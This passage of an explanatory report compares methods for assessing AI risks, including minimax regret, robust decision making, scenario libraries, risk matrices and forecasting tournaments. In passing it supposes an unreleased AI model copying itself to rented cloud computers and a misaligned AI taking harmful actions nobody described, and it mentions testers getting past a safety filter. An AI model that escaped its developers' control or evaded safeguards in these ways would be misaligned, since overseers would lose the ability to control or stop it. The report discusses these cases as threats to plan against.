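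This is an advantage, but the calculation is the same as giving the worst case a probability of α and the best case the rest. An official who chooses 10% might be expressing an attitude to danger or a belief about the odds, and an outsider cannot tell which. The rule also leaves out every outcome in between, so the cost of misuse with safeguards could rise from $40 million to $250 million without changing any score. Farber mentions a variant that includes the middle outcomes, but it requires probabilities for them. Since decision scientists have not settled on one rule, Farber mainly asks agencies to explain which technique they used and why.

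### How robust decision making works

Both rules take the list of options as given, whereas robust decision making uses the scenarios to improve it. Analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, how the parties would judge success, and the possible relationships among these. A computer then runs each option through hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which the option does badly. People study the failures, revise the options and run the tests again.

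Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the process on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. RAND experts stood in for the interested parties, and the analysts used four measures of success to reflect their different values. No fixed policy proved robust. After rejecting several candidates, the analysts chose a policy that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts its measures every year to meet them, subject to limits on cost. They then asked the stand-ins to imagine surprises that would break with current trends, and tested the policy against those too. The policy still failed in a few futures, so the analysts finished by describing the bet a government would make by not protecting itself against them.

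The AI developer can do something similar on a small scale. Releasing with safeguards does badly only in the severe scenario. Suppose the firm finds that most of the $300 million cost in that scenario comes from the weeks it would take to notice the problem and withdraw the model. It therefore designs a staged release that starts with a few hundred vetted customers and specifies in advance which warning signs would trigger a withdrawal. If the staged release costs $35 million in the harmless scenario, $50 million with misuse and $120 million in the severe scenario, its regrets are $35 million, $10 million and $40 million. Its largest regret is half the largest regret for delay.

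Lempert and colleagues allow probabilities but consider them more useful late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. They would then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, if the chance of misuse is 25%, the staged release has the lowest expected cost when the chance of the severe scenario is between about 7% and 49%. Advocates of numerical estimates recommend similar break-even reasoning, so they disagree with Lempert and colleagues partly about when to introduce probabilities.

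The method still depends on estimates of what each action would cost in each scenario, and these can be as poorly grounded as probabilities. If releasing with safeguards cost $150 million in the severe scenario instead of $300 million, its largest regret would be $70 million, and it would beat delay in the original table. Lempert and colleagues would also vary these estimates, along with the assumptions about how the system works, but they acknowledge that a computer can vary numbers more easily than the structure of a model. This is a serious practical limit for AI risks, because researchers have not agreed on that structure.

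### Choosing the scenarios

Critics object that anyone choosing which scenarios to include implicitly judges how likely they are. If the firm removes the severe scenario from the original table, the largest regrets are $60 million for releasing now, $20 million for releasing with safeguards and $80 million for delay, so the firm would release with safeguards. The severe scenario can determine the choice however unlikely it is, unless the firm leaves it out, which treats it as impossible.

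Adding a scenario can have the same effect. Suppose that during the delay a rival takes the firm's customers with a less safe model. Delay then costs $1 billion, and either kind of release costs $100 million. The largest regret from delay rises to $900 million, so safeguards again have the smallest maximum regret, even with the severe scenario in the table. Someone who wanted a particular answer could probably find a scenario to produce it.

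Lempert and colleagues reply that a scenario is plausible if no available information refutes it, and that analysts should err on the side of including too many scenarios. Omitting one can leave a plan with an unnoticed weakness, while including an impossible one does less damage because analysts can examine it more closely and remove it if it affects the choice.

The reply works well when the scenarios are meant to expose weaknesses, as in the design of the staged release. It is less convincing as a defence of minimax regret, because no available information rules out either the severe accident or the rival's success. Deciding which to take seriously requires a judgement of likelihood, though only a rough one. People who cannot agree whether a chance is 2% or 5% may still agree that it is too large to ignore.

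Analysts can reduce the influence of any single scenario by counting how often each option keeps its regret below some limit. In the original table, with a limit of $30 million, safeguards do so in two scenarios and the other options in one. With a limit of $100 million, delay does so in all three and the others in two. Which option does best therefore depends on the limit, and also on how many similar scenarios the list contains. For example, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of things to prepare.

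### Planning for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to plan for AI crises without ranking them by likelihood. They criticise the assessment behind Britain's national risk register, which excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. An official who cannot estimate a likelihood may therefore have no place to record a new kind of risk, but can still work out what a response would require. If an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down.

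The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To make the selection of scenarios transparent, Mengesha and colleagues choose three two-way distinctions for each class and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, they ask whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. When several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the more severe one, which biases the library towards extreme cases.

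They then list capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed AI model. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm, while another counts only those that would be indispensable in the worst cases.

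In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of them in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start work on them before anyone agreed on how likely a crisis was or how cautious to be. Naming a lead institution for each type of crisis would also cost little.

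The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the five require a capability to be at least moderately effective, so they tend to select the same ones. The fifth counts only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, and gave a different ranking. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. Mengesha and colleagues describe their results as illustrative. They also concede that an unweighted scenario library is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. They acknowledge that adding explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid.

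### Catastrophes nobody has imagined

A plan can pass every test and still fail in a future that nobody thought to include. Lempert and colleagues rely partly on diverse scenarios to reduce this risk. The scenarios do not need to include the actual future if one of them is similar enough to reveal the same weakness. A firm that prepares to withdraw an AI model quickly in case of theft may also be able to withdraw it for a reason the firm never considered. But diverse scenarios offer little protection if the computer model that generates them omits the relevant cause.

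Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three co-authors propose a more organised search for unimagined catastrophes in *Dark Speculation*. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and with what consequences. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the story is over a given period and how large the losses would be. The first team combines these figures with estimates from real events, publishes the result and writes another story. Each round describes a previously unimagined catastrophe so that people can estimate its risk and look for ways to prevent it.

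Their precedent is the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and injured workers. The exercise shows that a government can get insurers to put figures on an attack that has never happened. It is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is the harder question for AI.

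Carpenter and the co-authors also built a mathematical model of the process. Suppose recorded AI incidents cost $10 million a year on average. The underwriters give an imagined catastrophe a 1% chance each year and a loss of $2 billion, which adds $20 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who does not take part in the exercise might still think of this catastrophe, with probability π. In the model, the analyst's average error is

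(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly frequency of the catastrophe and ξ is its average loss. If π is 25%, the analyst underestimates the annual loss by $15 million. The model also implies that such an analyst will underestimate how much losses vary. The benefit of the exercise is greatest in the early rounds, and smaller if other analysts get better at imagining catastrophes by themselves. The organisers should stop when another round would cost more than it is worth.

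These results assume that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, because the formula compares the analyst's estimates with theirs rather than with the true values. If the true chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, the correct total is $12 million a year. The combined estimate of $30 million is then $18 million too high, while the analyst's average estimate of $15 million is only $3 million too high. The paper discusses this danger and relies on the separation between the two groups, since underwriters who did not write a frightening story are freer to call it improbable. This separation helps only if the underwriters are less anxious than the writers and know enough to judge how likely the story is.

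The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently and at a constant rate. Carpenter and the co-authors accept that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new technique. They add that some of the work should stay secret because publishing the stories could teach malicious people. They also note that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that nobody had described, so their proposal leaves an unknown amount of risk unaccounted for. They say the best way to find out whether the proposal is useful is to try it.

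The stories may be useful even if the probability estimates are poor. In one of them, an attacker follows an AI model's instructions to make a poison but needs access to a laboratory. Security agencies could watch laboratories that hold the necessary materials. A planner could test whether a strategy is robust against such stories without using the underwriters' estimates of likelihood, but would still need some idea of the losses.

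### The role of a risk register

A risk register built for robust planning would mainly record the futures in which the current plan fails and what the organisation will do if one of them begins to appear. Lempert and colleagues expect robust strategies to be adaptive, meaning that people revise them as new information arrives, so the register can also list the warning signs that would prompt a revision. An entry for the imaginary developer's staged release might look like this.

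| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current plan | Staged release to vetted customers |
| Where it fails | Someone steals a copy of the model, so the firm cannot withdraw it |
| Largest regret among tested scenarios | $40 million; theft not yet tested |
| Warning signs | Unexplained transfers of large files; attempts to enter the servers that store the model |
| Prepared response | Disconnect the servers, alert the authorities and postpone the next stage |
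| Owner | Head of security |
| Review | Before each stage, or as soon as a warning sign appears |

This entry gives the head of security more to act on than "3 of 5, possible" would, but it doesn't show whether a firm with limited money should work on theft before fraud or discrimination. The firm could compare how many scenarios each measure improves, and by how much, but the choice of scenarios would then influence the budget. For common harms with good records, such as payment fraud, a likelihood estimate is a better guide, and the register can keep one. Signatories to the European Code of Practice would need likelihood estimates for systemic risks anyway.

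## Do risk matrices and registers rank risks correctly?

Organisations that can't afford to address every risk often sort their register by score. They usually use a risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood category and an impact category into a risk rating. The imaginary AI developer gave ransomware 3 of 5 for likelihood and 4 of 5 for impact. It might multiply these to get 12 out of 25, colour the entry amber, and deal with it after every risk that scored 15 or more. This order can be wrong even if every estimate behind the scores is accurate.

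### A lower score for a larger loss

Suppose the firm divides likelihood into five equal bands of 20 percentage points and impact into five equal bands of $20 million.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Likelihood × impact | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 41% | $41 million | 3 × 3 | 9 | $16.8 million |
| Data leak | 39% | $79 million | 2 × 4 | 8 | $30.8 million |

The firm would deal with the fraud first, although the leak has nearly twice the expected loss. The fraud is just above the bottom of both its bands, and the leak is just below the top of both. Expected losses range from $16 million to $36 million in the fraud's cell and from $12 million to $32 million in the leak's, so the firm cannot tell from the scores which risk has the larger expected loss.

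Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, attributes the problem to multiplying ordinal scores. The numbers 1 to 5 only put the ratings in order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" makes no sense, and replacing the words with 3 and 2 only makes the result, 6, look meaningful.

Matrices that assign ratings directly, without multiplying, can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency category. An ounce counts as negligible damage, so the first machine's leak is rated "medium", while the second's is rated "high". But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

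### Cox's theorem

The fuel example comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox, who also showed that better design cannot entirely remove such errors. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) treats a matrix as a summary of expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the reasoning. If probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a smaller probability has to go with a larger impact. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts through cells and no grid can follow it exactly.

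Cox then asked what a matrix with red, yellow and green cells should achieve at a minimum, and set three requirements:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Between-ness:** if probability and impact both rise gradually, a risk cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** cells that contain equally large risks have the same colour, as far as possible. The rule is strict only for red and green.

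Cox proved that a matrix can meet all three only if the left column (lowest impact) and the bottom row (lowest likelihood) are all green, and nothing in the next column or row is red. For a three-by-three matrix, this leaves a single colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner.

This matrix can reliably rank only a small share of pairs of risks. If probability and impact are independent and every value is equally likely, the chance that one of two random risks is red and the other green is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. In every other case, the two risks share a colour, or one is yellow and could be larger or smaller than the other. Cox estimated that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

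That share depends on the grid and on what the reader sees. A four-by-four matrix with Cox's colouring separates about 22% of random pairs. On the five-by-five grid in the fraud example, a reader who knew each risk's cell could order about 54% of pairs with certainty. The firm loses much of this information when it reduces the 25 cells to three colours, so a board would learn more from seeing each risk's cell than its colour.

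The theorem also implies that a matrix with three equal likelihood bands must rate an event with a 30% chance of causing the worst possible loss as green. Few safety managers would accept that, and the military standard in the fuel example rates an improbable catastrophe as "medium". The result shows that equal bands are too coarse for risks with small probabilities, not that such an event is unimportant.

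### Matrices in the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed how engineers use risk matrices, and JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their review. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They narrowed these to 30 by dropping papers published before 2000, keeping only those that both recommended and showed a matrix, and removing repeated examples. Most of the 30 had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

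The papers also differed on whether a higher score meant a more serious risk (25 papers) or a less serious one (five). This choice can change the ranking. If 1 is the worst category instead of 5, the payment fraud still scores 3 × 3 = 9, while the data leak scores 4 × 2 = 8. A lower score is now worse, so the leak ranks above the fraud, although the estimates for both are unchanged. Here the change happens to correct the error, but making lower scores worse produces other errors. For example, it would rank a 90% chance of losing $10 million above a 50% chance of losing $50 million.

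Thomas and his co-authors then varied the width of the categories and found that, with one exception, the ranking also changed. In the fraud example, moving the border between the second and third likelihood bands from 40% to 38% would raise the data leak's score from 8 to 12. There is no accepted method for choosing the borders, and JPT reports that many engineers use the ones in their company's manual.

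The reviewers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they did not follow any decisions themselves. They reviewed papers that promoted matrices, so their evidence shows that the published designs are arbitrary. It does not show how much money or safety the companies lost as a result.

### Why rare catastrophes are the hardest case

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the example behind it. The matrix has four cells. A risk is "high" if likelihood and impact are both high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose the borders between low and high are 50% and $50 million, and every risk's percentage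 chance and loss in millions of dollars add up to 75.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| In between | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| Rare and large | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

Every "medium" risk of this kind has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so a manager who used the ratings to choose between them would be wrong every time and would do better by tossing a coin.

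Negative correlation can produce a perverse ranking but does not always do so, because the result also depends on where the risks lie on the grid. If the two numbers always added up to 120 instead of 75, every risk would be rated medium or high, and every high risk would have a larger expected loss than every medium one.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many, perhaps most, uses of risk matrices, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most damaging events. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since fraud and factual errors are common but usually do limited harm, while a catastrophe would do enormous harm but has not happened.

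The outermost bands make this worse because they often have no limit. JPT describes a matrix whose top impact category is any loss above $20 million, so a loss just over $20 million would get the same impact rating as a $50 billion one, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. If the AI developer's top band is "$80 million or more", a 2% chance of losing $5 billion scores 1 × 5 = 5 and a 50% chance of losing $50 million scores 9, even though the expected losses are $100 million and $25 million respectively. The bottom likelihood band has the same problem, since a 2% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1.

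Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether real data produce such errors, using 12 infections that can pass through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, strong enough to cause concern. Their matrix still put the larger risks in the higher colour categories, although risks within the green category differed by a factor of 1,000. They produced a reversal only after adding four invented data points from a curve fitted to the real ones, and concluded that the problem was limited in practice.

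Their choice of bands probably helped. Each frequency band covered a tenfold range, so the matrix separated one in a million from one in a thousand. With five equal bands of 20 percentage points, nine of the 12 infections would have fallen in the lowest likelihood band. They also had frequency data, which AI developers lack for the worst risks.

### Verbal categories and rounding

Many matrices label their categories with words, and the European Code of Practice lets a developer state just "probability: unlikely". In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues published an experiment on how readers understand the likelihood terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. Readers' estimates varied widely and were too close to the middle of the scale, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel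 intended and "very likely" to mean a lower one. Printing the numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the definitions.

Experts have the same difficulty. Intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. An American general who worked on the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion still regretted years later not insisting on figures, because others had misread the word "fair" in the Joint Chiefs' assessment (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

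Vague categories also give people room to choose a convenient answer. Under a car-safety standard that Krisper discusses, engineers rate how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. One category is "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next is "once a month or more often" for an average driver. A situation that arises six times a year fits neither clearly. Engineers have a reason to choose the lower category if it moves a component out of the strictest safety class, because that can halve the development effort.

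Definitions would remove this ambiguity, but sorting estimates into categories would still discard information. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal categories, including those recommended for intelligence analysts, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. They suggest adding numerical estimates to verbal descriptions rather than dropping the words. Their evidence comes from questions about world politics whose answers became known, so it can support fine distinctions between AI risks only if forecasters are similarly skilled at assessing those risks.

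Rounding does more damage when analysts use the result in a later calculation. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of rounding a 12% risk of famine to 10%, which makes every later figure that depends on it one-sixth too low. If an analyst rounded five probabilities in an AI risk model from 12% to 10% and then multiplied them, the final probability would be 60% too low. Lewis would keep the 12% and say separately how resilient it is, meaning how much further evidence might move it. Aven similarly advises giving a probability along with a note on the strength of the knowledge behind it.

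A category can also hide the comparison a decision depends on. The firm considering the $10 million safeguard should buy it if the chance of a $1 billion loss is above 1%. If the firm's lowest likelihood band covers everything below 2%, a 0.2% chance and a 1.9% chance are both rated "1 of 5", and the director who has to approve the purchase cannot tell from the rating whether the estimate is above 1%.

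### Redesigned matrices

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested whether a better layout would help people compare risks. They used the likelihood bands of Britain's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. Risks in each band are about five times as likely as those in the band below. Labelling the bands 1 to 5 hides this, because moving a risk from 4 to 3 looks the same as moving it from 2 to 1 but lowers its probability by many more percentage points.

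In the first experiment, 1,426 members of the British public answered questions about imaginary floods. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. The harder questions asked people to compare risks, such as which of two had fallen more in likelihood. All four groups averaged between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells was detectably better than the text, and the difference was small.

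The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied whether each category was explained in a separate key or on the axes (or, for the text, in the paragraph itself). The table gives average scores out of 18.

| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
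| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4. The benefit remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer straight from the new labels. The grid mattered much less, since a paragraph of text with the new labels and a separate key did about as well as the best matrices. A firm could therefore get most of the improvement by changing the numbers in its register, without drawing a grid.

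Even the best group got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong. The participants were members of the public who had just been shown the format, and those who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard one. The results are therefore better evidence of how readers will understand a published register than of how trained risk managers perform.

Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, report that the British government used the growing cells in its 2020 register. They also found that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, even when this was not the better choice, and that highly numerate people showed the strongest bias. An AI developer's risk committee might therefore favour a small improvement that turns an entry from amber to green over a larger one that leaves it amber. Sutherland and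 Protopopescu advise against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

### What matrices and registers do well

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead, especially in inexperienced or biased hands, but defends them as a quick way to produce and present workshop results. Talbot adds that they are cheap enough for simple risks such as lifting heavy boxes, that many successful organisations use them, and that researchers have hardly studied their benefits. The success of those organisations is weak evidence, since it may have nothing to do with their matrices. The point about cost is stronger, because a month of quantitative modelling would not be justified for a risk that a supervisor can fix by providing a trolley.

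Talbot also argues that critics ignore the evaluation stage of the ISO 31000 process, which comes after the ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly want organisations to use matrices to start a discussion about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are, and to inform decisions rather than determine them. This is a good defence of using matrices in a workshop, where the people who chose the ratings can explain them, but it doesn't help a board that receives only the matrix's colours.

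Better bands would repair some of the faults. Suppose every likelihood band and every impact band covers a fivefold range, and the firm adds the two scores instead of multiplying them. A risk rated 2 and 4 then correctly gets the same total as one rated 3 and 3, because moving down one likelihood band offsets moving up one impact band. When two totals differ by one, the lower-ranked risk can still be up to five times as large as the other. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is always right.

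This guarantee requires every band to have an upper and a lower limit. The lowest band in the British register, below 0.2%, has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk still get the same rating. A firm concerned about rare catastrophes needs several more bands at the bottom of its scale.

A register is also useful apart from its scores. The ransomware entry has an owner, a list of measures and a review date, and the owner would have to check the filters by that date whether the score was 12 or 8. A firm could delete the scores and still have a useful list of who must do what. The scores do harm mainly when the firm uses them to decide what to fund or ignore.

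Even with more accurate scores, the register would not reliably show which safeguards to fund. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that funding measures in order of priority may not produce the best set when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose the AI developer can afford two of three safeguards, each with an even chance of working. An input filter would save $10 million if it worked, an output filter $9 million and an identity check on customers $8 million. The two filters rank highest, but if both depend on the same untested detection method, they will succeed or fail together, leaving a 50% chance of saving nothing. With the input filter and the identity check, that chance falls to 25% if the two work independently, and the average saving is only $0.5 million lower. A cautious firm would choose the input filter and the identity check, but it could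 not see their advantage from separate scores for each safeguard.

### A banded method for AI risks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a risk matrix for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, the approach used in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. They argue that nobody can give exact probabilities for unprecedented harms, but that assessors can reasonably choose between broad probability bands.

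The assessors list an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at the highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and write scenarios that lead from it to harm. They then estimate the probability of each step. For example, the chance that the model has a dangerous capability might be 50%, the chance that someone misuses it 20%, and the chance that the misuse causes the harm 9%, which gives 0.9% overall. Test results can support individual estimates. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it.

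Next, the assessors convert the estimates into bands. Most likelihood bands cover a tenfold range. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for economic damage and other harms. A table assigns each combination of likelihood and severity a risk level from 0 to 9.

The method easily passes Cox's test of weak consistency, because every scenario at level 9 has at least 350,000 expected deaths and every scenario at level 0 has fewer than 0.01. The table also gives weight to rare catastrophes, placing a one-in-50-million chance of killing 500 million people at level 6, the same as a 5% chance of killing 1,000.

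The intermediate levels are much less reliable. Level 6 covers scenarios with 5 to 500,000 expected deaths, and a scenario at a lower level can have far more expected deaths than one at a higher level.

| Scenario | Likelihood band | Severity band | Risk level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% chance of 800 deaths | 10–100% | 700 to 40,000 | 7 | 88 |
| 0.9% chance of 3 million deaths | 0.1–1% | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 6 | 27,000 |

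The scenario with the lower rating has about 300 times as many expected deaths. One cause is the width of the severity bands. The band from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths gives two scenarios the same severity rating even if one would kill almost 90 times as many people as the other. More bands, each covering a tenfold range, would make the largest reversals much smaller.

The way Wisakanto and colleagues combine ratings creates other problems. When team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, the final rating is the highest estimate, to avoid understating the risk. A larger team will therefore tend to produce higher ratings for the same AI system. The summary page also shows the highest level in each group of scenarios, so a system with one scenario at level 7 looks the same there as a system with twenty. A separate grid shows how many scenarios are in each cell, so a regulator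 comparing two systems would need to look at both the grid and the summary page.

The most useful output may be the log, where assessors must record their evidence, their assumptions and how far the result depends on them. A reader who doubts a "6" can use the log to go back to the 0.9% and the 3 million deaths and multiply them. Wisakanto and colleagues described an early test version of the tool and left later studies to check whether different teams would give the same system the same ratings.

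## Can estimates of AI risk be calibrated?

Better bands do not make the estimates that go into them more accurate. When assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' method multiply a 50% chance by a 20% chance and a 9% chance, the result is only as reliable as those three judgements. One way to test such judgements is to compare many of them with what happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

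### Scoring a forecast

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose 30 of a security company's 100 clients suffer a breach in a year. A forecaster who gave every client a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but would not help the company decide which clients to protect. That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

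The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a breach an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

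The table compares three forecasters. Two of them identify the same 50 clients as high-risk, and all 30 breaches occur in that group.

| Forecaster | High-risk clients | Other clients | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no discrimination | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated, good discrimination | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Overconfident, good discrimination | 90% | 0% | 0.165 |

The average score has three parts:

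Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base-rate uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the score for forecasting the overall 30% for every client. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's breach rate (60% or 0%) and the overall 30%, which is 0.09. The overconfident forecaster said 90% where the true frequency was 60%. Squaring that error of 0.3 and averaging over all the clients adds 0.045. This forecaster's score is therefore 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.165, which is still better than the 0.21 for treating every client alike.

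Forecasting scores can be compared only on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes geopolitical tournaments in which superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146 and regular forecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.195.

### Why rare events resist scoring

If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at about 300 trials, so an analyst needs about that many without an event to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. An AI developer that released ten models a year would need 30 years to reach 300, and by then its models would have little in common with the early ones.

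The Brier score barely penalises errors about rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed with an example of two forecasters. If the true chance of an accident is 0.1%, overstating it tenfold worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.00008 on average, although an error of that size can easily reverse a decision.

A single accident would discredit a risk estimate of one in a million, but a decade without accidents would do very little to confirm it.

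### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They revised their forecasts in teams, explained them in writing, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median estimates for AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

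| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

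Prizes on the long-range questions rewarded predicting other people's forecasts, and the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the five best-scoring AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. Better forecasters may worry less, but the superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came entirely from predicting each other. They may know each other's opinions, because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

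The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat. The 3% figure is the median estimate of 29 people who volunteered for months of work on this subject, so AI researchers in general might answer differently.

### How accurate the forecasters were

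By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (for competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

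| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the percentages in each column, and the ratio of the two products would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four to one.

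General optimism about technology may also help explain why the experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

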